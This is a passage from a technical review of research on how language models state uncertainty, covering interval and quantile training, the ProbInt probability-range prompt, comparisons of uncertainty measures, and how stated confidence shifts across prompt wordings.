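Correction leaves the model unchanged, but training with a proper score might teach it to give better bounds. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses this kind of training for single confidence numbers. The model gets a reward for a correct answer and a penalty based on the Brier score of its stated confidence, so for any given answer it does best by stating its actual chance of being right.

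For quantiles, the corresponding penalty is the *pinball loss*. At the 5th percentile, the loss is 0.05 for each unit by which the truth is above the stated value and 0.95 for each unit by which it is below. Adding the losses for the 5th and 95th percentiles and multiplying by 20 gives the interval score at the 90% level, so training on these two quantiles is equivalent to training on the interval score. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) trains models for tables of data rather than text. Its reward includes the interval score and separate terms for width, so that models can't rely on enormous intervals to achieve coverage.

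This kind of training works on language models, at least for narrow tasks. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) trained models to predict quantiles for the prices of Amazon products, used cars and boats. Mistral-7B, a small open model, had calibration errors of only 0.04 to 0.07, and its intervals were comparatively narrow. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) rewarded a model for the whole distribution of its sampled predictions. The coverage of its 90% intervals was off by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.15 after ordinary supervised training and 0.42 after training that rewarded only small squared errors. These figures were measured after the variances had also been recalibrated, so they don't reflect the training alone.

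Neither method trains a model to write two bounds in a reply. The first uses special model outputs for the quantiles, and the second measures uncertainty by the spread of repeated answers. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) comes closer by training an open OpenAI model to reason about a program's running time and then state a probability for each of several bins. One version of its reward includes the continuous ranked probability score, which Renda and colleagues also used.

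A model trained on the interval score for its written bounds could reduce its penalty just by learning to give wider ranges in general, much as a fixed correction does. Its ranges would have to be wider on the questions where its errors are larger to show that it had learned more than this, preferably on subjects absent from its training.

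## What do models report when asked for a lower and an upper probability?

Conformal adjustment can't correct probability ranges the way it corrects quantity intervals. The outcome of a claim is 1 or 0, so widening the ranges until they contained the outcomes would turn nearly all of them into [0, 1]. Researchers can only word the request carefully and check whether the replies have the properties that ranges should have. Yang and colleagues have done this most thoroughly, and most of the evidence comes from their experiments. The numbers here are from their March 2026 preprint, which appeared in conference proceedings that August.

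The main prompt, *ProbInt*, lists candidate answers to a question and asks for two probabilities for each: "the smallest probability you consider plausible" that the answer is correct, and "the largest probability you consider defensible". The prompt also requires the lower probabilities of all the answers to sum to no more than 1, and a program resends it until a reply meets this requirement. For multiple-choice questions, the candidates are the printed options. For open questions, an earlier prompt asks the model to list every answer that could be correct on some reasonable reading.

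ProbInt doesn't specify how implausible a probability has to be before the model should leave it out of the range, whereas a request for a 90% interval specifies how often the interval may miss. If one model gives [0.65, 0.75] and another gives [0.4, 0.9] for the same answer, both could be following the instruction.

### The limit on the lower bounds

Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of Australia and gives a lower bound of 0.7 for Canberra and 0.5 for Sydney. Only one of them can be the capital, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and no set of probabilities satisfies both bounds. Somebody who treated the bounds as buying prices would pay $1.20 for two tickets, each worth $1 if its city is the capital, and get back at most $1.

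Models readily break this kind of rule when they judge each answer separately. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on four-option MMLU questions. For each option, they asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. Exactly one option is correct, so the four confidences should sum to 100%. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, the average sum was between about 198% and 315%, depending on whether the researchers measured confidence as a percentage, a phrase such as "somewhat high", or the token probability of "true". When the prompt presented each option as the user's answer, the sums fell to between about 135% and 243%.

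The set-up probably explains part of the excess. The models saw one option per prompt, so they couldn't adjust their confidence in it to fit their confidence in the other three. ProbInt asks about all the answers in one reply and states the limit, so models should find the limit much easier to keep. These sums are a good reason to check the replies, but they don't show how often GPT-5 or Gemini would break the limit in ProbInt's format.

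Passing the check is also weak evidence that the ranges are good. A model can pass by giving [0, 1] for every answer, since the lower bounds then sum to zero. If the list of answers is complete, the upper bounds should sum to at least 1, because one of the answers must be correct. Yang and colleagues state this rule but don't enforce it, because their measure for a whole question uses only the lower bounds.

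The limit is unsuitable for questions with several correct answers. In the Cricket World Cup question, for example, a model could reasonably give England and Wales a lower bound of 0.9 each because they were joint hosts, but the program would reject those bounds because they sum to 1.8. In the theory behind the method, the probabilities are the chances of sampling each answer, which must sum to 1. But the prompt asks for the probability that each answer is correct, and those probabilities can sum to more than 1 when two answers can be correct at once.

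### Measuring how much a reply leaves open

Yang and colleagues use the range's width to measure uncertainty about a single answer. For a whole question, they subtract the sum of the lower bounds from 1. Suppose a model gives these ranges for the capital of Australia:

| Answer | Lower | Upper | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Sydney | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

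The lower bounds sum to 0.8, so the measure for the question is 0.2, which is the share of probability the model did not assign to any particular answer.

This is a shortcut for *maximum mean imprecision*, the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of answers, such as "Canberra or Sydney". The number of groups doubles with each extra answer, so a question with ten answers has 1,024 groups. If the bounds are consistent, the shortcut is never smaller than the exact value, but it can be much larger. In the example, Sydney and Melbourne can have a combined probability of at most 0.45, so Canberra must have at least 0.55, which narrows its range to [0.55, 0.6]. Melbourne's range similarly narrows to [0.15, 0.2], and Sydney's is already 0.05 wide. The exact value is therefore 0.05. The shortcut gives four times as much because it ignores the upper bounds.

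The two measures can also conflict. If the model raised Canberra's upper bound to 0.9, the width of Canberra's interval would be 0.4, while the measure for the whole question would still be 0.2. Canberra's probability can't be 0.9, because Sydney and Melbourne have at least 0.3 between them, but the program would accept the reply.

Open-ended questions create another problem, because the model's list of answers may be incomplete. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and has exact probabilities of 0.5 for Canberra, 0.2 for Sydney, 0.1 for Melbourne and 0.2 for all the cities it didn't list. The intervals for the three listed cities have zero width, but the measure for the question is still 0.2, because it counts the probability of missing answers as undecided.

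### Prices, repeated runs and possibilities

Yang and colleagues also tested three other prompts. The first, DeFinetti, asks, for each answer, the most the model would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if that answer is correct. The prices must sum to exactly $1. The score is the entropy of the prices, which is highest when they are all equal. Buying prices are normally lower probabilities, but requiring them to sum to $1 makes each one a single probability, so this prompt can't produce a range. Yang and colleagues use it to measure ambiguity in the question, not missing knowledge.

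The *Credal* method builds a range from single probabilities, usually from five runs of the same prompt, so the width of the range measures how much the probabilities vary between runs. It takes more compute than ProbInt because it needs several replies.

With the third prompt, the model gives each answer a *possibility score* from 0 ("impossible") to 1 ("fully plausible"). It also rates how plausible it is that the correct answer isn't on the list. Possibility scores don't have to sum to 1, since several answers can be fully plausible at once. The uncertainty is the second-highest score divided by the highest. If Canberra gets 0.9, Sydney gets 0.3 and every other answer scores lower, the uncertainty is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.

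### A test with shifted letters

To test whether widths reflect missing knowledge, Yang and colleagues invented a task that let them control how much the model knew. The model sees example words alongside their transformed versions and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new word. In the main version, the rule replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, then rotates the letters by one position. "APPLE" becomes "NCCYR" in the first step and, if the last letter moves to the front, "RNCCY" in the second.

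The researchers then changed each output letter to lower case at random with a fixed probability. The model can't predict which letters will change, however many examples it sees, so knowledge can't remove this ambiguity. More examples do help the model learn the rule, which reduces the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. The researchers ignored capitals when they marked the answers. They used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with five sets of examples and five runs on each.

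In one experiment, researchers showed the model 80 examples and raised the chance of lower case from 0 to 0.5. The uncertainty from point confidences (1 minus the confidence) and the entropy of the betting prices both rose roughly in proportion. The widths of the ProbInt and Credal ranges stayed nearly flat, and the possibility measure changed somewhat. The theory predicts this pattern, since the model's knowledge of the rule was about the same throughout.

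The other experiment fixed the chance of lower case at 0.25 and varied the number of examples up to 80. With more examples, the model made fewer errors, and the ProbInt widths closely followed the error rate down. The Credal and possibility measures also fell. The uncertainty measured from point confidences rose, even though the answers improved.

The point confidences may have been more sensible than they look. For a four-letter word, the chance that every letter stays in capitals is 0.75^4, or about 0.32. If the model counted capitalization as part of a correct answer, it should have become less confident in its exact answer as it learned that capitals were unpredictable, even though it was also learning the rule. Its confidence would then have been based on a different criterion from the one the researchers used for marking. A prompt telling the model to ignore capitals might have produced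 point confidences that tracked the error well.

Even under this reading, a range would have distinguished the two kinds of uncertainty. A model that had fully learned both the rule and the chance of lower case could report a range as narrow as [0.31, 0.33], even though the probability is low. A point confidence of 0.32 could come from that model or from one that had only partly learned the rule. This is the study's strongest support for ranges, because the researchers controlled what the model could learn.

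A simpler possible explanation for the result is that the model narrows its ranges whenever the prompt contains more examples, without assessing how well it has learned the rule. Its widths would track the error just as closely, because the error also falls with the number of examples. An experiment could test this by adding examples that repeat earlier ones or follow unrelated rules. If the widths fell while the error didn't, the model would be responding to the amount of text.

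Yang and colleagues also combined answers from three OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano. Each model gave probabilities for the same list of transformed words, and the range for each word ran from the lowest probability to the highest. The width of this range indicated which answers were correct much better than the average did. Averaging hides disagreement, since probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have the same average as three probabilities of 0.5.

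### Do wide ranges go with wrong answers?

Researchers don't control what a model knows about ordinary questions, so Yang and colleagues checked whether it gives wider ranges to its wrong answers. They tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and on the questions in MAQA and AmbigQA that have a single correct answer. MAQA and AmbigQA are collections of open questions, some of them deliberately ambiguous.

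This table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of wrong answers from right ones. The researchers used 200 questions from each set and repeated every experiment five times. The second number in each cell is the standard deviation over those repeats.

| Model and questions | Point confidence | Confidence in the best of four answers | ProbInt width | Credal width | Possibility |
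|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 ± 0.019 | 0.873 ± 0.014 | 0.862 ± 0.008 | 0.880 ± 0.012 | 0.874 ± 0.022 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 ± 0.019 | 0.767 ± 0.009 | 0.771 ± 0.006 | 0.775 ± 0.007 | 0.723 ± 0.018 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 ± 0.014 | 0.767 ± 0.014 | 0.771 ± 0.004 | 0.793 ± 0.013 | 0.743 ± 0.023 |
| Gemini, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 ± 0.022 | 0.765 ± 0.023 | 0.786 ± 0.029 | 0.747 ± 0.020 | 0.786 ± 0.016 |
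| Gemini, MAQA | 0.689 ± 0.026 | 0.703 ± 0.029 | 0.730 ± 0.009 | 0.698 ± 0.020 | 0.681 ± 0.011 |
| Gemini, AmbigQA | 0.669 ± 0.021 | 0.670 ± 0.009 | 0.713 ± 0.019 | 0.598 ± 0.047 | 0.678 ± 0.009 |

For GPT-5, ProbInt and point confidence did about equally well, with differences of 0.003, 0.013 and −0.004, all within the noise. For Gemini, ProbInt was better by 0.04 to 0.05 on all three sets. Each of these gaps is a little over three standard errors if the repeats were independent. If all five repeats used the same 200 questions, the standard deviations leave out the variation that comes from the choice of questions, so the evidence is weaker.

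ProbInt has the best average rank of the ten methods in the study, 2.33, compared with 4.17 for point confidence. But a difference of 0.003 can affect the ranks as much as one of 0.05, so they make the advantage look more uniform than it is. ProbInt may be most useful because it did reasonably well everywhere. The Credal method, by contrast, was best on all three sets for GPT-5 but dropped to 0.598 for Gemini on AmbigQA, not far above chance.

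ProbInt also differs from point confidence in two ways, because it asks for ranges and makes the model consider all the candidate answers instead of only the one it chose. The second column of the table helps to separate these effects, because there the model listed four answers with a single probability for each. This alone raised Gemini's AUROC on MMLU-Pro from 0.733 to 0.765, more than halfway to ProbInt's 0.786. Possibility scores, which also cover several answers but aren't ranges, reached 0.786 as well. On AmbigQA, listing four answers made no difference, but ProbInt still gained 0.04. The ranges therefore seem to have helped Gemini there, though the gain could have come from something else about the ProbInt prompt.

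A model might also derive its widths from a point confidence. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so a range with a lower bound of 0.95 can be at most 0.05 wide, while one with a lower bound of 0.5 can be up to 0.5 wide. Suppose a model always made the width half the distance between its confidence and 1. A confidence of 0.9 would get a width of 0.05, and one of 0.6 a width of 0.2. Ordering answers by width would then be the same as ordering them by confidence, so the AUROCs would be identical. GPT-5's results are close to this. In the letter-shifting test, however, GPT-5-mini's ranges became narrower with more examples although its point confidence fell. The rule would have made them wider, so the model doesn't seem to have followed it in that task.

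The researchers could test this on the replies they already have by comparing the AUROC of the width with those of the lower bound and the midpoint. They could also take answers with similar midpoints, say between 0.7 and 0.75, and check whether the wrong ones still have wider ranges. If so, the width would contain information that a single number from the same reply doesn't.

### Ambiguous questions

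The betting prices did best at separating ambiguous questions from clear ones. Asking a model directly for the probability that a question is ambiguous worked less well on MAQA. Yang and colleagues suggest that ambiguity becomes detectable only when the model has to spread its probability over particular answers. But their betting prompt also includes instructions to consider unclear names, alternative interpretations and the possibility that several answers are equally correct. Those instructions could have helped even without the prices.

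When questions are ambiguous and the model also lacks knowledge, the researchers multiply the entropy of the prices by the measure from a range. The product separated right answers from wrong ones better than the other methods they tried. Multiplying avoids having to choose a common scale for the two scores. But if a question is completely clear, the entropy can be close to zero, which makes the product close to zero even if the model has little idea of the answer and its range is therefore wide.

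The marking on ambiguous questions also favours scores that respond to ambiguity. The researchers compared each reply with one reference answer and counted other valid answers as wrong. If the reference answer to the Cricket World Cup question were "England", a reply of "Wales" would be marked wrong. A high score for ambiguity therefore predicts some of these errors simply because the model may have picked a different valid answer.

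To avoid relying on a single reference answer, Yang and colleagues ran another test using versions of MAQA and AmbigQA that come with a reference distribution, estimated from how often each answer occurs together with the question in a large collection of text. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far the model's probabilities are from that distribution, and is zero when they match. If the reference and the model both give England and Wales 0.5 each, the divergence is zero, even though the question is still ambiguous. If the model instead gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

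Yang and colleagues use this divergence as a proxy for the model's missing knowledge. ProbInt's measure for a whole question followed it more closely than the usual confidence scores did. This is encouraging, but the test again checks only ordering, and the reference is only a count of what people have written. The questions are also open-ended, so the relationship could partly reflect incomplete lists. If the model omits a common answer, its divergence rises, and it may also leave more probability unassigned to the answers it did list.

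The measure of ambiguity itself was the entropy of the reference distribution. The betting prices ranked 73% of question pairs in the same order as this entropy, compared with 66% for the entropy of the model's predicted answers. Random scores would agree on about half.

### Which bound do the models act on?

A probability range doesn't determine a choice, so Yang and colleagues looked for a rule that would reproduce models' choices. On AmbigQA, they compared each chosen answer with the answers four rules would pick. *Maximin* cautiously picks the answer with the highest lower bound, and *maximax* picks the one with the highest upper bound. The other two rules use single probabilities. One picks the answer with the highest probability, and the other averages the model's probabilities over several clarified versions of the question and picks the answer with the highest average.

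All four rules matched the models' answers in most cases, and maximin matched best. Yang and colleagues present this as agreement between the models' predictions and a rational rule for imprecise probabilities. The match suggests, but may not show, that the models have ranges of probabilities and act cautiously on them.

However, the way the ranges are built could produce the same result. The prompt limits the sum of the lower bounds, so at most one answer can have a lower bound above 0.5, which pushes the model to favour one answer. The prompt doesn't limit the upper bounds, so a model that is undecided between two answers can give both an upper bound of 0.9. Maximax then has to break the tie arbitrarily and will often not select the model's choice, while maximin will.

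With only two candidate answers, maximin and maximax should always pick the same one. If one of the two must be correct, the lower bound for Canberra is 1 minus the upper bound for Sydney, and vice versa. The answer with the higher lower bound therefore also has the higher upper bound. When the two rules pick different answers, at least one bound is inconsistent with the others. The upper bounds are more likely to be wrong, because the program doesn't check them.

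With three or more answers, the rules can disagree even if all the bounds are consistent with each other. Suppose A has the range [0.4, 0.45], B has [0.3, 0.6] and C has [0, 0.3]. Maximin picks A, while maximax and a midpoint rule both pick B. Repeatedly choosing answers like A on such questions would be evidence of caution. An overall match rate can't show this, because on most questions one answer has both the highest lower bound and the highest upper bound. A midpoint rule would also be a fairer comparison than the two rules based on single probabilities. Those rules use numbers from different prompts, which could explain their lower match rates.

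Other evidence suggests that a single number may account for most of what good models do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about an event from many of its outputs about the same case, and uses this belief to predict other outputs. It then tests how well a single stated probability predicts them instead. For the best models, that number recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but it did significantly worse for weak models. The paper didn't test ranges, which may explain some of the rest, though for the best models the rest is small in these tasks.

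### Are the bounds in the right place?

None of the tests so far checks whether the bounds are correct. Yang and colleagues don't count how often claims with similar ranges turn out true. They also don't score the ranges with Singh and colleagues' randomized rule, although two of Yang's coauthors, Muandet and Chau, helped develop it.

The collected replies would be enough for a rough check. If 50 of a model's answers had ranges close to [0.6, 0.8], the share of correct ones would vary by about six percentage points by chance. A share of 40% would be clear evidence of faulty ranges, but 57% would not. The ranges for the options that the model didn't choose would provide many more claims to check. The researchers would also have to report the typical width, because a range of [0, 1] always passes the check.

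Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, ran a check of this kind, but on ranges they constructed rather than ranges the models reported. For each of several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained five *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model to a task. The adapters differed in their training settings and in their sample of training data. Each answer's range ran from the lowest to the highest probability that the five versions gave it. They then grouped answers to multiple-choice questions by confidence. In 24 of 30 groups, the share of correct answers lay within the bounds, without any later correction.

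The researchers also use a stricter decision rule than maximin. The model commits to an answer only if its lower bound is above the upper bound of every other answer. Otherwise, it returns every answer it can't rule out. With the ranges in the first table, it would commit to Canberra, because 0.5 is above 0.25. If Sydney's upper bound were 0.5 or more, it would return both cities. On the multiple-choice questions, the models committed 73 to 91% of the time, and 89 to 98% of those answers were correct. When the researchers corrupted the questions' background text, the commitment rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71%.

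Constructed ranges can therefore be roughly accurate and useful for deciding when to answer. This finding doesn't apply to ProbInt, which relies on what one model writes, whereas Manchingal and colleagues read the probabilities directly from several trained versions of a model. Their work does show that the missing test is practical.

Another gap is the ranges' typical width. The AUROCs would be the same if GPT-5's ranges were typically 0.05 wide and Gemini's 0.4. A user who got "between 0.6 and 0.8" from both models wouldn't know whether that range was unusually wide for one and unusually narrow for the other. The vague thresholds in the prompt make such differences between models likely. Comparing widths on the same questions would show how large the differences are, and comparing the widths with the share of correct answers would show which model's ranges are closer to the right size.

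Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the ProbInt experiments as of October 2026. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model interprets the prompt correctly and states its uncertainty in an approximately rational way, and that they can't fully verify the second assumption. The method also depends on the model recognising the alternatives. If a model asked for Australia's capital doesn't include Canberra among the candidates, its ranges for Sydney and Melbourne can look consistent even though the correct answer is missing.

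## Do reported ranges match how far answers move between prompts?

The single probability a model gives for a claim can change with the phrasing of the question. If those probabilities run from 0.48 to 0.70 across several phrasings, a reported range of [0.60, 0.70] leaves out some of the model's own answers. This comparison doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true, so it also works for forecasts and other claims that nobody can settle yet.

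### The direct test

One way to test this is to write a claim, such as that Lyon is more than 400 km from Paris, in five ways that mean the same thing. The tester asks the model for a point confidence under each wording, in a new conversation each time. The tester then asks for a range, also in a new conversation, because a model that has just written 0.62 will probably place its range around that number. Suppose the point confidences are 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.66 and 0.70, and the range is [0.60, 0.70]. The range contains three of the five. No range 0.10 wide could contain more, so the problem is the range's width, not its position.

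One claim proves little, so a researcher can use a few hundred to check whether the ranges contain the point confidences, whether the model gives wider ranges to claims whose point confidences move more between prompts, and whether the ranges stay the same when the researcher rewords the request for them.

A range of [0, 1] contains every point confidence, so a fair test has to penalize width. The interval score can do this here because a point confidence is a number the researcher observes. It fails when the target is the truth of a claim, which is either 0 or 1. At the 90% level, the score is the range's width plus 20 times its average miss, and lower is better. The range [0.60, 0.70] has a width of 0.10 and misses the five numbers by 0.034 on average, so it scores 0.10 + 20 × 0.034 = 0.78. The range [0.48, 0.70] would score 0.22, and [0, 1] would score 1. The researcher has to pick the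 level because the usual request for a range doesn't specify how many of the model's own answers it should contain.

One can correlate the width of each range with the standard deviation of the point confidences for the same claim across wordings. The gap between the lowest and highest confidence would be a worse measure because it grows with the number of wordings. If the confidences follow a bell curve, the gap averages about 2.3 standard deviations for five wordings and about 3.7 for twenty. Even a standard deviation is typically off by about a third when estimated from only five numbers, and this error pulls the correlation towards zero, so ten or twenty wordings per claim would be better.

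The ranges might also move between prompts. If a model gives [0.60, 0.70] under one wording and [0.40, 0.50] under another, a user who sees only one gets a false impression of precision. A simple measure of agreement between two overlapping ranges is the length they share divided by the length they cover together. For [0.60, 0.70] and [0.65, 0.80], that is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. Negating the claim is also a useful test because the original range determines what the new one should be. A model that gives [0.60, 0.70] for "more than 400 km" should give [0.30, 0.40] for "400 km or less".

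A reported range can be much wider than the movement in point confidences between prompts without being wrong. Someone who knows nothing about an untossed coin can give the range [0.1, 0.9] for heads and still answer 0.5 however the question is worded. But if the range is narrow and the point confidences move a lot, some of them fall outside the range, which is inconsistent. It is therefore fairer to check whether a model's point confidences fall within its range than to expect range width to correlate strongly with movement.

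As of October 2026, no published study seems to have run this test on probability ranges, though a workshop paper or blog post could easily have done so. Yang and colleagues come closest, because they collected both direct ranges and ranges built from five runs. Comparing the two widths question by question would test only the run-to-run spread, since the five runs used the same prompt.

### Why width and movement could rise together anyway

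Even if wider ranges went with larger movement between prompts, the model might still have no information about how far its answers move, because both depend on position on the probability scale. Near 0 or 1, point confidences have little room to move and ranges have little room to be wide. If a change of wording doubles the odds a model assigns to a claim, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.67, but one of 0.95 becomes only 0.97. A model that just gave wider ranges in the middle of the scale would produce a strong correlation over a mixed set of claims.

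Difficulty has the same effect. A model may give a wide range for the population of an obscure town because it has rarely seen the name, and its point confidences may vary between prompts for the same reason. The width would still be a useful warning, but the model could produce it just by recognising that the topic is unfamiliar, without any access to how its answers vary for that claim.

A researcher can control for both by grouping claims that have similar average point confidence (for example, between 0.6 and 0.7) and come from questions the model answers correctly about equally often, then checking whether wider ranges still go with more movement within each group. As a second check, the researcher can give each claim another claim's range from the same group and recalculate the interval scores. If the swapped ranges score as well as the originals, their widths hold no information about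 the particular claim.

Expressing width and movement as ratios of odds also helps. The range [0.60, 0.70] runs from odds of 1.5 to 2.33, a ratio of 1.6, while the point confidences from 0.48 to 0.70 cover a ratio of 2.5. This removes most of the effect of position, but it fails when a model states a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so matching is safer.

Some of the movement between wordings may be random variation between runs. If a model's answers to one unchanged prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05, then five wordings tried once each will show about the same spread even if the wording makes no difference. Trying each wording several times and comparing the averages separates the effect of wording from the variation between runs.

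### How far point confidences move

The first half of the test measures how far point confidences move between prompts, which doesn't require ranges. Several studies have done something similar, with results that vary from almost no movement to a great deal.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, on four sets of factual questions. In the main experiment, the researchers kept each question the same and varied the instruction to answer it, for example "answer the question" or "provide an answer to the question". In another, they varied the request for confidence. Kim and Kang gave five open models ready-made answers and asked how confident they were in them. They separately measured how the token probability of a fixed answer depends on the preceding text. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how to make models withhold doubtful answers. To check that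 stated confidence was reliable enough to use, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the whole request in several wordings.

| What changed | Measure | Size of the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer | Standard deviation of point confidence per question | 0.014 |
| Request for confidence | Standard deviation of point confidence per question | 0.087 |
| Spelling of a correct answer | Average change in point confidence | 0.114 |
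| Text before a fixed answer | Change in average token probability | 0.583 |
| Wording of the whole request | Brier score over all questions | at most about 0.02 |

The largest figure is for token probabilities, not stated confidence. Most of the effect came from the instruction in the prompt, and little from where the answer began. A tester who used token probabilities instead of stated ones would therefore find almost every reported range far too narrow, but would learn little about the ranges.

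The figures of 0.014 and 0.087 come from the same paper, but from changes to different parts of the prompt. The model stated its confidence in response to a separate request, made after it had answered. In the main experiment that request stayed the same, so there was little reason for the number to change, and the typical spread was 0.014. When the request used a different scale or a different word for "confidence", the typical spread was 0.087, about six times as large.

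The choice of wordings could decide the result of the direct test. Suppose the point confidences for a claim follow a bell curve and the model's range is 0.10 wide and centred on their average. The range would contain nearly all of them if their standard deviation were 0.014, but only about 43% if it were 0.087. The same range would look wider than necessary in one study and far too narrow in the other, so anyone who runs the test has to justify the set of wordings.

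The low figure also leaves out the cases where the model was least stable. *Calibration Is Not Enough* compared confidences only between wordings that produced the same answer as the default wording. This filter kept an average of 88% of wordings on TriviaQA's trivia questions, but only 64% on PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. The filter makes sense because different answers should have different confidences, but for a user who asks once, a change of answer is also a form of instability.

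An average of 0.014 can also hide very large movements on a few questions. The paper gives an example in which the model's answers were equivalent under all ten wordings, but the standard deviation of its stated confidence was about 0.5, the largest value possible. For that to happen, confidence must be near 0 for about half the wordings and near 1 for the rest. If just under 3% of questions had a standard deviation this large and the others didn't move at all, the average would be 0.014.

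Stated confidence may also be stable across wordings because it barely changes even when the answer does. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, stated confidence differed more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning, but only by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the question set. A model that gave a confidence of 0.95 and a range of [0.9, 1] for every question would pass the containment test perfectly, so the test is informative only if the point confidences vary between claims for good reasons.

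Kim and Kang's tests with ready-made answers show that stated confidence can depend more on how an answer is spelled than on whether it is correct. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave a correct answer 0.114 more confidence in its standard form than in the first alternative listed. Where the two forms were identical, the difference was −0.002, so noise doesn't explain the effect. Across all four question sets, a correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs it received less.

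The standard form matched the models' own correct answer in 77% of cases, against 18% for the alternative, so the models may have treated an unfamiliar form as a different and possibly wrong answer. If so, the movement was partly a response to apparent evidence. A careful direct test would reword the claim without changing names or spellings, or check separately that the model treats the two versions as equivalent.

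### Stable averages and moving answers

Zong and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt had almost no effect on the Brier score of stated confidence. Across four versions of the prompt, the score on PopQA's 14,267 questions stayed between about 0.33 and 0.35. Changing the scale from 0–1 to 0–20 or 0–100 made a similarly small difference. They also tried five versions on nine subjects from MMLU-Pro, where the score varied by less than 0.03 in eight subjects and by about 0.05 in history, which had only 381 questions.

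These are averages over whole question sets, which can stay the same while individual confidences change. Suppose a model answers two questions correctly, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 under one wording and 0.6 and 0.9 under another. The average confidence, the Brier score and the calibration error are all unchanged, although each confidence has moved by 0.3. On MMLU-Pro the researchers also used the median confidence from ten calls per question, which removes most run-to-run spread. Their results are reassuring for someone setting one confidence threshold for thousands of questions. But they don't show that a single answer would have got the same confidence under another wording, and a range for a single claim has to account for that possible change.

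None of these experiments reworded the question. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* did so with 24 scenarios, trying each twice. The researchers calculated probabilities from the models' token probabilities and then calibrated them, rather than using stated confidences. They set a limit in advance on how far a paraphrase could shift these probabilities. One model stayed within the limit in 93.8% of cases and the other in all of them. The order of the evidence in the prompt did affect the probabilities. Adding an irrelevant administrative sentence moved about 5% of the probability between outcomes in one model and 7% in the other.

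Those results suggest starting the direct test with plain paraphrases, then adding irrelevant sentences and changes of order. None of these changes gives the model new evidence, so an ideal forecaster would ignore them. But paraphrases alone may move the answers so little that even very narrow ranges would pass.

### What single intervals leave out

For quantity intervals there is indirect evidence, mostly from GPT-4o-mini. Bahaj and colleagues, who asked for intervals at five confidence levels, also combined several intervals for the same question into one that runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. These are the shares that contained the true answer:

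| Questions | One interval | Three combined | Nine combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 18.3% | 33.9% | 55.0% |
| Medicine | 60.3% | 70.6% | 81.8% |
| MMLU | 68.0% | 76.1% | 84.6% |

Some increase is inevitable, because a combined interval contains everything its parts contain and also fills the gaps between them. Combining "10 to 20" with "50 to 60" gives "10 to 60", which contains 35 although neither original did. But if the model had given nearly the same interval every time, combining nine would have changed little. The large increases mean that the intervals differed a lot between runs, so a single interval leaves out many values the model would have included on another run.

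The rise was largest on finance questions, at about 37 percentage points, but single intervals also missed most often there. Combining nine intervals recovered about half of the misses in each set (45% on finance, 54% on medicine and 52% on MMLU).

The nine intervals came from prompts that asked for different confidence levels. This can't explain much, since GPT-4o-mini's coverage hardly changed with the level. A more serious problem is that the combined interval wasn't compared with a single interval of the same width. If stretching one interval around its own midpoint to that width raised coverage just as much, the scatter between runs would only be a reason to widen the interval. If the combined interval did better, the scatter would also show in which direction the truth is likely to lie.

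The perception tunnel hypothesis that Epstein and colleagues proposed predicts how much coverage should increase when intervals are combined. If each run reports on a random slice containing a share β of the model's distribution, a single interval with an allowed miss rate of α covers β(1 − α) of the distribution. The positions of three random slices span half of the remaining 1 − β on average, so three combined intervals should cover β(1 − α) + (1 − β)/2. At the 90% level, single intervals covered 60.4% of the medical answers, which gives a β of about 0.67 and a prediction of 76.8% for three combined. Bahaj and colleagues measured 70.6%. Measured coverage was also below the prediction on MMLU (76.2% against 80.3%) and much further below it on finance (34.5% against 58.4%).

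The variation between intervals was therefore less useful than the theory requires, most of all on finance. The simplest explanation is that the runs shared some of their error. If a model misreads a question or lacks the relevant fact, every run is likely to be off in the same direction. In Zou and Liu's experiments, repeated draws from newer models shared nearly all of their error, so combining those models' intervals would probably help much less.

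### Token probabilities against written intervals

Epstein and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's written intervals with those implied by its token probabilities. For each FermiEval question, they asked the model for the power of ten as a single whole number and recorded the probabilities of up to twenty candidates for the first token. They then collected numbers, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passed the target, such as 90%. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.35 to 13, 0.30 to 12, 0.20 to 14, 0.10 to 15 and 0.05 to 11. The 90% set is 12 to 15, because the three most probable numbers total only 0.85 and adding 15 brings the total to 0.95.

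| Level | Written intervals contain the answer | Sets from token probabilities contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

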